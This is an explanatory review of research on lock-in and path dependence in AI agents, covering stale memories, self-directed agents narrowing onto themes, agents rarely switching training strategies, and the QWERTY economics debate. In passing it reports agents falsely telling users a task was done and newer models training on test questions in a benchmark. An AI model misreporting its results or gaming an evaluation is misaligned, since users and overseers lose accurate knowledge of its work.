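*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a method that had worked for an agent stops working. Six models used simulated services such as a calendar and a task list. After an agent had completed one task, the researchers changed a detail of the service without announcing it. For example, a calendar that had stored participants under "attendees" now expected "guests". It still accepted requests that used "attendees", but saved the event without any participants.

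In one version of the experiment, the documentation didn't fully explain how the service worked. Agents with up-to-date experience succeeded 100% of the time and agents without experience 63%, but agents with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time. Agents with outdated experience did badly even when the documentation was complete, because they rarely consulted it. Most of them also told the user that the task was done.

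More experience made the problem worse. With complete documentation, success after a change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. This fits the idea that each repetition strengthens the habit. Moving the experience out of the conversation and into a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script reduced the harm, but outdated experience still lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points relative to valid experience, compared with 53 points when the experience was in the conversation.

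Agents also copied good habits. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, the agents checked their own work 84% of the time, compared with 30% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. Their success rate after a change rose from 46% to 88%. So an agent can also learn from an early record to notice when its other records are wrong.

Overwriting memories can also lead agents to repeat failed actions. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents whose memory only grew with agents that rewrote theirs at each step. The rewritten memories usually lost a website's error messages within a few steps. After a website first rejected an action, the agents that rewrote their memory tried it again 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the others. As a compromise, *MoM* proposes that the software keep an old value but mark it as replaced,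 so the agent can restore it if the update turns out to be wrong.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied an agent that wrote its own append-only memory store, and found that marking entries changed outcomes only when the marks tracked whether the entries were true. An agent that judges its notes using other notes from the same store may not mark them accurately.

### Do the earliest entries win?

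The experiments show that agents imitate their stored records, copy the errors in them and give less varied answers when they use memory. The claim that the earliest entries have the most influence in the long run is an inference, based on the fact that by day thirty a note from day one has had more chances to be retrieved and copied than a note from day twenty.

Age alone doesn't give a memory an advantage. The neglected glacier note in the recency example was as old as the ant note. Old entries are also at a disadvantage because recency scores favour new notes, repeated rewriting gradually removes details, and deletion rules remove whatever the agent has stopped using. An early subject benefits from being stored first only if it keeps coming up.

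None of these studies changed only the first entry and then followed the agent's later choices. Xiong and colleagues started all their storage policies from the same records, Tan and colleagues placed the preference at a random point in the history, and Zhang and colleagues hid all earlier lessons at once. In the closest test of a bad start, researchers added errors to AgentDriver's starting records, and its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. But the agent stored nothing new in that test, so it had no later records to use instead of the first ones.

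## Do agents that choose their own goals get stuck on early themes?

Agents that choose their own goals often settle into a narrow range of activity, but much of this narrowing seems to come from the model rather than from early events in the run. When researchers have started the same agent several times, it has often taken up the same general kind of activity. The specific subjects seem to vary more, so chance events early in a run may influence which ones the agent chooses.

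Telling these explanations apart requires repeated runs. If a hundred copies of the ant agent all settle on the same theme, the cause is a default. If some settle on ants and others on glaciers, something during the runs must have made them diverge, and only this result indicates path dependence. Even then, the first choice may not be the cause, because an event on day twenty could also have split the runs.

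### Six models with no task

Szeider ran a small version of this test, with three ten-cycle runs of each model. The agents had no external task, but they had a memory database and could message a human operator. Szeider found three patterns. Some agents set themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
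|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 runs | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 runs | 1 run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 run | 2 runs |
| Grok 4 | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The top three rows suggest that models have default behaviours. If the choice of model made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that three or more of the six models would each show a single pattern in all their runs. But Szeider goes too far in calling this behaviour deterministic, because a model that set itself projects in only 70% of its runs would still do so in all three runs about a third of the time.

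Each of the other three models produced different kinds of runs, so early accidents could have mattered. Grok 4 produced one run of each kind even at temperature 0. The operator's replies could also have steered some runs. In one Opus run, the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator questioned a connection it had drawn between its own nature and a theorem in logic. But the number of messages sent to the operator doesn't explain which models varied. Opus sent an average of 7.7 per run and philosophised every time, while Grok sent 2.0 and produced all three kinds of runs.

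In the o3 run on ant colonies, the agent stayed on one subject for ten cycles without repeating itself. It first set itself the goal of building a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as the first topic. In cycles 3 to 5 it came up with "negative pheromones", a signal that drives simulated ants away from bad routes, and designed an algorithm around them. It then analysed the algorithm mathematically, planned an experiment and wrote a Python program, which it could not run. In cycle 10 it traced through the program by hand and found four bugs. Each stage built on the one before, so this looks more like specialisation than being stuck. All three o3 runs turned into projects, so starting projects is probably a default. The choice of ants may have been an accident, but finding out would take many more runs from the same start.

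Whether a run looks narrow also depends on whether one considers the agent's subjects or what it does with them. The Opus agent went from a puzzle about identity to a simulation of simple life forms, then to logic, a theory of consciousness and chaos theory. It changed subjects every cycle or two, but it applied nearly all of them to itself.

Szeider's software guarded against repetition by comparing the meaning of the agent's reflections across cycles. It showed the agent a warning when the similarity passed 70%, and a stronger one at 80%, but the agent was free to ignore them. The warning rarely appeared in ten cycles, so the agents were probably not repeating the same reflection. But an agent can avoid the warning and still stay on one theme, for example by moving from pheromone formulas to Python code while still working on ants.

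Szeider also gave each run's history to all six models after the tenth cycle and asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (on a par with a human). Grok averaged 1.0 when it continued its own histories and 9.3 when it continued Sonnet's. For o3, the averages were 1.0 and 5.3. An inherited history can therefore change what a model says about itself. But the models answered only one question, so this doesn't show that they would have chosen different projects.

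### Agents that do little or repeat themselves

Szeider's agents all found something to do, but many models don't. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models folders of public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. In 80.3% of the 1,800 runs with no assigned task, which lasted up to 50 turns each, the agent wrote no file and continued until it hit the turn or time limit. Across the whole study, including runs with a task, agents spent 27% of their turns rereading files.

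Results varied more across models than across prompts. The share of open-ended runs in which the agent produced a document or set itself a task ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B. Models that produced more in these folders generally also produced more in a nearly empty one, which is strong evidence that the models have default behaviors. For most of these models, the default was to have no theme.

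A model's default behavior also depends on the software around it. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once and stopped at the ninth turn. In Szeider's experiment, the same model spent ten cycles studying itself, but there the software restarted it after every reply and the prompt described its existence as a series of cycles. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents also kept no memories from one run to the next, so early choices had little time to shape later ones.

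An agent with stored memory can still repeat itself because it remembers too little. When Nachkov and colleagues let their small Qwen3-4B agent invent its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that tested for perfect or square numbers. They attribute these choices to the model's training data, where such exercises are common.

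The agent also repeated tasks because of gaps in its notes, as when it wrote down a task's result but not the task itself. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task, the actions it took and the result.

The agent lost advice in the same way. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its choices in the next run but didn't store the request, so the change didn't last. This is the opposite of lock-in, because early events had too little effect. Clearing this agent's memory would probably make it repeat itself more. Nachkov and colleagues give no counts, so it is hard to tell how often each kind of repetition happened.

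### Runs that stay close to their starting point

Longer runs can narrow even when the agents' wording keeps changing. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another with no topic, goal or assigned role. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and ran each one three times for 1,000 rounds.

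The researchers turned the text from each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The agents kept using new words, but the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 from the first ten. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, varied more in meaning.

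Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. They report that separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly close together, while different models ended up in partly different regions. This suggests that each model seems to narrow toward its own default. A single model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way, so the effect doesn't depend on agents influencing one another. None of the 13 remedies they tried reliably restored coherent variety.

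However, some of their figures leave room for early accidents. In 200-round runs at temperature 0, the average distances were:

| Model | From a run's own start | Between separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The runs were two to three times as far from one another as from their own beginnings. Early lock-in would produce this pattern, because each run would start in a slightly different place and stay near it. But the runs came from two of the older models, with three runs each, and nobody swapped the openings to see whether the later conversation would change too.

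Li studied a similar narrowing, which he calls "self-locking", in a simulated character. Eight models each continued the life of the same fictional person for 40 days, with five events a day. By day 11, every model had reached a five-day stretch in which at least 90% of events repeated a kind of activity that had already appeared. Averaged over the whole run, that share was between 95.2% and 97.6%, depending on the model.

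These numbers are weak evidence of whether the models became stuck over time. Li sorted each model's events into only 10 or 11 kinds of activity, so repeats were almost inevitable. An agent that picked among 11 kinds at random would be expected to reach 90% by day 10 and to average about 95%.

A finer count gives better evidence of narrowing. Each model's 200 events covered only 24 to 42 themes, and the 50 events of the last ten days added two to eight new ones. But Li ran each model once in this comparison, always with the same character, so the themes could have come from the model, the character description or chance events early in the run. When he ran one model again at a higher temperature, its events covered the same number of kinds of activity but in different proportions, with events about family care falling from 63 to 42. The range of activities may have been fairly fixed while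 their balance could shift, although the higher temperature may have caused that shift.

### Runs that end up in different places

Groups of agents that start from the same point can also build quite different worlds. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) told three agents to "Explore and play!" in ten runs of 100 cycles each. The agents' only memory of earlier cycles was messages and a shared text store, and both decayed. The software gradually scrambled the letters and numbers in old entries, then deleted them after about 16 cycles.

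An early idea could survive only if the agents kept copying it from old notes into new ones, and they often did. Some invented names lasted for almost the whole run, long after the original entry had disappeared. One group kept returning to a "Memory Palace", another to a "Void Garden" and a third to a "Ghost-Orchard".

The groups also developed different ways of using the store. Some kept adding to a few large entries, others wrote new entries for each cycle, and others created hundreds of descriptive titles that themselves served as a kind of memory. Jones and Hauert ran two combinations of models five times each, and both combinations produced all three approaches, so the choice of models can't explain the differences.

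Defaults still shaped these runs. All ten groups started naming entries after the cycle number, presumably because the prompt included it. But the share of text they stored under such names ranged from 40% to 98%, so events within each run seem to have affected how far the agents took the habit.

This is good evidence that runs can narrow to different themes, but weaker evidence that the earliest choices determine which ones. Jones and Hauert didn't replace an early name or compare how long early and late inventions survived. A run can also change direction well after it starts. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes a simulation of five agents that began with no preferences, with a feedback loop that strengthens an agent's existing tendencies. One agent became impulsive by step 7 and stayed that way, while another changed its dominant disposition twice and settled only at step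 508. Because the designers built the feedback in, the simulation can't show how often ordinary agents behave like this.

### Six agents over twelve weeks

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these deployments, followed six agents in the outside world for about twelve weeks. The agents ran on a modified version of OpenClaw, so each one started up with files it had written about itself. They had no assigned task and could use the internet, publish their work, and talk to people and to one another.

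An arbitrary early timer setting shaped how one agent described itself. At first, the software woke the agent every five minutes, even overnight, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its identity file around the greeting "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." Later sessions would begin by reading this file.

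Masumori and colleagues tested whether the agents were becoming different from one another by comparing embeddings of what each agent wrote when nobody had messaged it. They used a silhouette score, which is high when each agent's texts resemble one another more than they resemble other agents' texts. The score was close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. The score for the agents' conversations on Discord, a chat service, stayed near zero throughout, so a researcher who read only those conversations would have missed the change.

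The rise could mean that the agents' own histories led them to different places, but the six agents also ran on four different models, which may have had different defaults all along. Different defaults alone wouldn't explain why the score started near zero, but they may have become visible only once the agents were free to act on them. In late April, the researchers removed an instruction that the agents should have no independent goals and began describing them as "artificial life". Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards.

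People also helped the agents, which could have strengthened some interests more than others. The researchers opened accounts, fixed faults and added features that agents requested. Sami built a game largely because a stranger asked for one in a forum comment. The agents could also learn about the project they were part of, and several discussed it.

The best hint of path dependence comes from two agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sami mainly writes essays, while uro has composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The model alone can't explain this difference. But uro joined later, after the system had changed, so the two agents didn't start under the same conditions.

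An agent can also become more distinct from the others while keeping many interests. After about ten weeks, sami's memories formed 28 clusters, including ones on self-modification and failed attempts to earn money.

It would help to know how far each agent had moved from its original description of itself. *MicroVerse* (2026), a system for long simulations, keeps a fixed copy of each agent's initial values and goals alongside a version that the agent can edit. However, it shows the agent both versions before each decision, and this reminder might keep the agent close to its starting point.

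### Ten runs of the same society

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled study that started the same group of 50 agents ten times and compared the runs over about 65 hours. Each agent had a fixed personality and wrote its own memories. The agents had no goal and could decide whether to communicate and with whom.

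In all ten runs, the agents talked widely at first and then concentrated on a few partners. The longer two agents had been in touch, the more likely they were to continue. After seven hours of contact in a row, the chance that they would still be in contact the next hour was close to 90%. Once a pair fell silent, it had about a 1.4% chance of resuming in any given hour. This resembles the self-reinforcing choice in the urn models, except that the agents were choosing partners instead of subjects.

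The agents' starting personalities disposed certain agents to pair up, but chance also affected whether they did so in a given run. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as one would expect from how sociable each agent was. The researchers found this excess only in their main setup, and not when they changed the model or the set of personalities.

The first conversation modestly predicted whether two agents would form a lasting pair. If both expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits in their first two hours of contact, they were 1.24 to 1.30 times as likely as average to do so. For some poorly matched pairs, the figure was as low as 0.59. But the match in tone added no predictive power once the researchers accounted for how much the two agents talked, so it may only reflect an attraction that would have emerged anyway.

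Alisch and colleagues then tested the effect of history by giving agents another agent's accumulated memory while keeping the recipients' original personality instructions. On personality tests across 20 pairs of agents, the new memory moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the agent it came from. Swapping the personality instructions instead had a slightly smaller effect. When the researchers exchanged both the memories and the conversation histories of two agents in a running society, each behaved like the other from its next turn on.

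This is strong evidence that an agent's accumulated history can shape what it does, although all 20 pairs in the personality tests involved the same agent with an extreme authoritarian personality. The experiment also tested personality and social behaviour, not the choice of goals. Most importantly, it replaced the agent's whole history at once. If the ant agent's notes were replaced with a month of notes about glaciers, it might well carry on with glaciers, but that wouldn't tell us whether a single glacier essay on the first day would have had the same effect.

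## How often do agents on long tasks stay with their first strategy?

Agents with long assigned tasks rarely change strategy, though they should notice a failing approach more easily than self-directed agents do, because they can usually tell good results from bad. In the largest study so far, they changed strategy after only about one in fifty experiments. That figure reflects the agents' defaults as well as lock-in, because agents of the same kind mostly started with the same strategy.

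### Training a model in ten hours

Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent has ten hours and one specialised chip to improve a small language model. The runs covered four models and seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and health knowledge. The agent gets no starter code or set strategy and chooses its own data and training method, according to Epoch AI's page about the test, *PostTrainBench*.

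Lim and colleagues separate strategy from execution. They define a strategy by three things:

- the training algorithm
- the source of the training data, which can be an existing collection, text that a model generated during the run, or a mixture
- the sequence of training stages, such as one algorithm followed by another

Everything else counts as execution, including fixing bugs, reformatting data and adjusting the learning rate.

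Most agents began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, while a version that uses less compute trains only a small set of them. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers.

The switch rate measures how often an agent changes strategy:

switch rate = consecutive pairs of experiments with different strategies / all consecutive pairs

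A run with five experiments has four pairs of consecutive experiments, so one change of strategy gives a switch rate of 25%. Across all the runs, agents changed strategy in 74 of 3,557 pairs, or 2.1%. They changed the data source in 38 of these pairs, the algorithm in 35 and the training stages in one. The 35 algorithm changes came from 16 runs, and 15 of those changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning.

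The true switch rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could identify the data source in only 1,801 of 4,344 relevant experiments. If agents changed data equally often in the rest, the rate would be about 3.7%.

The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. The table shows each agent program's most common starting algorithm, among the 814 runs in which the researchers could identify one.

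| Agent program | Most common first algorithm | Share of runs | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning | 71.9% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | Cheaper fine-tuning | 89.5% | 1.6% |
| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning | 66.4% | 0.4% |

The difference between Claude Code and Codex held for every combination of benchmark and small model. Both the program and the language model it runs on may contribute to this default. In a smaller set of runs inside Claude Code, GLM-5.2, another company's model, used full fine-tuning in all 24 of its completed experiments.

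A low switch rate can be reasonable when the first strategy is working. On a test of calling software functions, Claude Code never changed strategy, but its models averaged 86%, so it had little reason to. Its low switch rate is more worrying on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where its models averaged about 5% and it changed strategy in only 10.6% of pairs. Codex averaged under 1% on the same problems and changed strategy in 2.5% of pairs.

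Changing strategy didn't always help. Lim and colleagues describe five changes of algorithm in detail. One raised the model's win rate on a writing test from 8% to 16.7%. Three brought small gains that could be noise, and one worsened an external measure of quality.

### Do agents lack the information to switch?

To describe what staying with a strategy costs, Lim and colleagues split the distance between an agent's score and the best possible score into two parts:

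total gap = (best score with any strategy − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − score achieved)

The first part is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose the best strategy could reach 70 points, the agent's first strategy could reach 55, and the agent scores 48. The strategy gap is 15 and the execution gap is 7. The agent can close the execution gap by working more carefully, but it can't score above 55 without changing strategy. In practice nobody knows the highest score that the best strategy or the first strategy could reach, so we can use the formula to describe the problem but not to calculate the gaps.

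Lim and colleagues then tested whether agents fail to switch because they lack information. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to train one small model for three benchmarks, with three runs per setting. The agent received three aids:

- a journal of its plans, results and lessons
- a library of advice drawn from 908 documents about training software
- an evaluator, a second agent that examined each trained model on request and suggested improvements

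The average score rose from 33.3% to 48.6%, and removing the evaluator reduced it the most, to 38.0%. However, in one run per benchmark, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

On HumanEval, a programming test, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews. It also wrote in the journal that the agent should abandon supervised fine-tuning because the gains were running out. The agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants with supervised fine-tuning.

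The 21 rejected suggestions are weaker evidence than they might appear, because the researchers counted each repeat of a suggestion separately and more than half came from the HumanEval run. But the evaluator ran on the same model as the main agent, so the model could evidently identify changes worth trying when reviewing the work. The main agent's role or its longer history may have kept it from acting on that advice.

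More computation didn't lead to a change of strategy. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens the agent used, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 percentage points. On AIME, the agent solved only one more problem with roughly 14 million additional tokens. The researchers tracked how many tokens the agent used but didn't vary how long it reasoned about strategy, so more deliberation at the right moment might still help.

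### Telling an agent to switch

In a more direct test, the researchers forked three completed runs, one per benchmark, from a point partway through. In one fork, they told the agent to switch to a particular alternative that included reinforcement learning. In the other, they asked it to reconsider its strategy but didn't suggest an alternative. Both forks had as much time left as the original run had at that point.

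| After the fork | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Telling the agent to switch strategies gave the best result on every benchmark. Asking it to reconsider did not, because in all three forks the agent kept supervised fine-tuning and changed only details such as the data mixture. In the AIME fork it did move from full fine-tuning to a form that needed less compute, but only because an earlier job was still using the chips.

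The agent could therefore carry out a better strategy that it hadn't chosen. But the researchers picked the fork points and the alternatives after seeing how the original runs ended, so the gain reflects both leaving the old strategy and the researchers' knowledge of what to try instead.

The original runs were also unusually weak. Three other runs with the same agent and aids averaged 77.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval. The instruction to switch brought one weak run closer to its benchmark's average and the other level with its own, so we can't infer how much a typical run would gain. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because there was only one fork of each kind per benchmark.

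### Default or lock-in?

A default alone could produce a low switch rate, and the differences between Claude Code and Codex suggest that defaults explain much of it.

The best evidence of lock-in comes from a test in which a person reviewed the agent's plan before training began. For AIME, the agent first proposed supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer told it to use this only as a brief warm-up for the answer format, then move to reinforcement learning. The agent revised its plan, found that the small model could already produce the right format, and skipped the warm-up.

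The agent then stuck with reinforcement learning. Its runs reached their best scores early, and most of the later training scored zero. The agent kept adjusting the same few settings and repeated attempts it had listed as failures in its journal. It didn't go back to its best saved model or reconsider the strategy. A preference for supervised fine-tuning can't explain this, since the bad results gave the agent a good reason to return to that method.

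The agent may, though, have carried on with reinforcement learning because a person had just asked for it and approved the plan. Lim and colleagues didn't test the agent with an unfamiliar starting strategy that nobody had told it to use.

A fixed default can't explain the difference between two of their other runs, in which the same agent with the same aids used opposite strategies. In one AIME run without human review, the agent trained only with reinforcement learning and three times rejected the evaluator's suggestion of a supervised warm-up. In the AIME run that the researchers later forked, it used only supervised fine-tuning, even after being asked to reconsider. Something during the runs must have caused the difference.

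Two runs are too few to show why they diverged or why each one kept its strategy. The agent may have been reluctant to waste the time it had spent, or frequency bias may have led it to repeat the most common action in its context.

Lim and colleagues ran the controlled tests on an older model, Opus 4.6, because newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, gave more erratic results or trained on the test questions. Fable 5's best HumanEval run scored 54.3%, compared with an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6 without the aids, but the researchers didn't test whether Fable 5 would abandon a failing strategy.

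### Longer projects and newer models

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer models longer and less clearly defined projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished research paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' two papers and rejected both.

One agent planned to explore for up to 42 hours and compare three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when its first method had given some encouraging results. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then decided to write a paper arguing that no such method could work, and kept to that plan for the remaining 110 hours.

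The second agent's behaviour resembles the hot stove effect more than it resembles sticking with a first success. The agent rejected promising ideas after small, weak tests, so it never found out whether better tests would have supported them.

The researchers had set up AI reviewers for the agents, and these reviewers repeatedly criticised both papers. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started helper agents with no memory of the failed work, but they rarely used them to begin again.

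Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol also produced a poor paper, but for a partly different reason. The agent spent most of its budget trying different hypotheses and left too little to develop one properly. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the failures reflect "epistemic lock-in", a lack of creativity or short-sightedness. The task also required a paper, so an agent that concluded its project had failed still had to submit one.

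Some models change course when results are bad. *From Search to Research* (2026) compared agents that looked for signals in financial data. When tests undermined an approach, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed how they measured or constructed the signal. Two lower-scoring models sometimes kept adjusting time windows and thresholds, and attributed poor results to the limits of the market. This is a qualitative comparison of selected runs, so it doesn't show how often agents switch strategies, but it suggests that agents may become less likely to stick with a failing strategy as models improve.

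The software around a model can also influence how widely it searches. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that designed neural networks. The agent never tried several directions listed in its instructions. When it gained access to research literature, the share of its proposals that changed code rose from a few percent to about three quarters, although the model was the same.

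Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied agents in machine-learning competitions. Early in a run, about 75% of one agent's recorded reasoning steps considered fundamentally different approaches. By the end, about 25% did, and most of the rest refined the current approach. But the agent's software always built on the highest-scoring solution so far, which favours refinement whatever the model's own tendency. Human competitors also tried fewer new ideas over time, though the decline was slower.

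The agents refined weak ideas as well as strong ones. After 87% of the 92 attempts that were highly original but scored poorly, the agents kept working on the same approach, and the typical improvement was zero. In one run, an agent found an unusual way to identify diseased cassava plants from photographs, then got the same accuracy six times in a row without trying another approach.

### Stopping after a partial success

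An agent can also stop exploring because it has found something that works moderately well. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learn2Play Bench* with 20 text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps an agent get promoted and hard work doesn't. The agents played each game five or ten times, and most could use what they learned in earlier rounds.

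In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make valuable gems. After one failed combination, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

Another Opus 5 agent used software that rewrote its instructions between rounds. After one early attempt to combine jade with opal failed, the new instructions banned whole classes of combinations the agent had never tested, which prevented it from collecting evidence against the ban. The agent scored 83 points in each of its last three rounds.

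These cases illustrate how agents can get stuck, but not how often they do. Li and colleagues also measured how much six Opus 5 setups and the three best human players in each game repeated their actions from one round to the next. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. After a round that went worse than the one before, agents set a new personal best in the next round 22% of the time, compared with 33% for people.

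This comparison favours the human players because the researchers selected people by their highest scores, which makes new personal bests more likely in the human records. Those records also contained only 39 setbacks. The average participant scored lower on the whole benchmark than any of the six agent setups. Repeating actions can be sensible once a player has found a good plan, so the similarity figures alone don't show that agents explored too little.

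### When a false explanation takes hold

*Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, suggests that agents also stay on a bad course because they tend to mistake a fluent, self-consistent explanation for established fact, which it calls "narrative lock-in". The explanation becomes part of the agent's working record and influences how the agent plans, acts and interprets new evidence.

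Suppose an agent has to find out why a shop's sales fell in March. It notices a price rise and decides this drove customers away. When it reads complaints about slow delivery, it assumes they came from people who were already annoyed about prices. When the shop's owner points out that the price rise came in April, the agent corrects the date but decides customers must have heard about it in advance.

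*Let It Go* argues that corrections from users, critic programs and the agent's own reflection often fail because they can carry over the same false premise. This is mainly an argument about why corrections fail. The paper describes tests of four models on eight types of task, but calls its results preliminary.

The explanation fits the GemForge agent, which treated an untested belief as a rule. It fits Lim and colleagues' HumanEval run less well, because the journal in that run correctly recorded that supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping, and the agent still didn't change strategy.

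You can't tell from an agent's consistent behaviour whether it has settled on the right answer. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an older model ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal activity across runs. When this activity was similar by the fourth step, the runs tended to have similar lengths and actions. But the activity didn't clearly differ between questions the model usually got right and questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer. On 23 questions, all ten runs were wrong, so starting again probably wouldn't have helped.

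## When is narrowing a fault, and when is it useful commitment?

Narrowing is a fault when an agent stays on a course because of how its run happened to begin, even though it could switch to a better one with reasonable effort. If there is no better course, or if the effort of switching would outweigh the benefit, the agent is right to stay. Economists have argued about this distinction since the 1980s, mostly using typewriters as their example.

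### The QWERTY dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still have the letters QWERTY in the top row. An inventor arrived at the layout by trial and error, rearranging the keys so that his typewriter's metal arms would jam less often. By the 1890s, better machines were removing that problem and rival layouts were on sale. QWERTY's early lead was small, with probably not many more than 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

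David gave three reasons why the layout won anyway. Typewriters and typists had to match, so offices bought the layout that typists knew, and typists learned the layout that offices owned. Each new QWERTY typist also made the layout a better choice for the next typist, as in Arthur's model. Finally, typists found it hard to learn a new layout, while manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

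David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) called the QWERTY case "highly problematic" and argued that economists were using "path dependence" for three different claims. The table applies each claim to the ant agent.

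| Degree of path dependence | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | The early choice lasts but does no harm | The agent saves its first note as plain text and uses plain text from then on |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | The agent builds an ant simulator, and a week later someone releases superb glacier data |
| Third | The choice is worse than a feasible alternative that someone knew about or could have found | The agent's own tests show that glacier essays would be better and easy to start, but it keeps writing about ants |

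Liebowitz and Margolis argue that writers often give evidence for the harmless kind of path dependence and then treat it as support for the avoidable kind. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of the critique in Reason magazine, accepts that the past influences the future but argues that this doesn't mean we are stuck with choices that no longer make sense.

Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of switching. If moving everyone to a new keyboard would cost more than the faster typing would save, keeping the old one is not a mistake. They point out that an early lead can disappear quickly. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, whose tapes ran longer, outsold it within months of arriving.

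Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in a laboratory test for markets that would stay with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This supports those who doubt that markets get stuck with inferior products. The argument about the QWERTY keyboard continues. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, write that David's article left many people with two misconceptions.

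An agent working alone differs from a market in two ways, one supporting each side of the argument. In a market, the first to adopt a better technology may bear costs that mostly benefit later users. The ant agent would itself benefit later from time spent learning about glaciers, so it has less excuse for an avoidable mistake. But Liebowitz and Margolis expect markets to correct such mistakes partly because someone can profit from doing so. The owner of a better technology can pay people to try it and recover the money later, whereas nobody makes money by getting the ant agent to switch topics.

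### The case for commitment

An agent that changes course too readily gains little from practice. On the learning curve used earlier for the ant agent, the first essay on a subject takes 60 minutes and the tenth takes 30. Thirty essays on one subject would take a little under 15 hours. If the agent switched to a new subject after every five essays, they would take about 23 hours, and if it switched after every essay, 30 hours.

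Exploration also uses up time that the agent needs for finishing, as happened to one of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

Other people may rely on the agent's choice as well. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railways, which have nearly always adopted the track width of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another. A coding agent that redesigns its file format every week causes compatibility problems for every program that reads its files.

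People rely on an AI companion's character. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studied Chinese users whose companions were disrupted by new regulation. These users judged whether a companion was still the same one partly by whether it could use their shared history and had kept its familiar manner. A complete archive wasn't enough if the companion no longer seemed to remember taking part. One user described feeling distressed when their companion's manner changed after a move to another platform.

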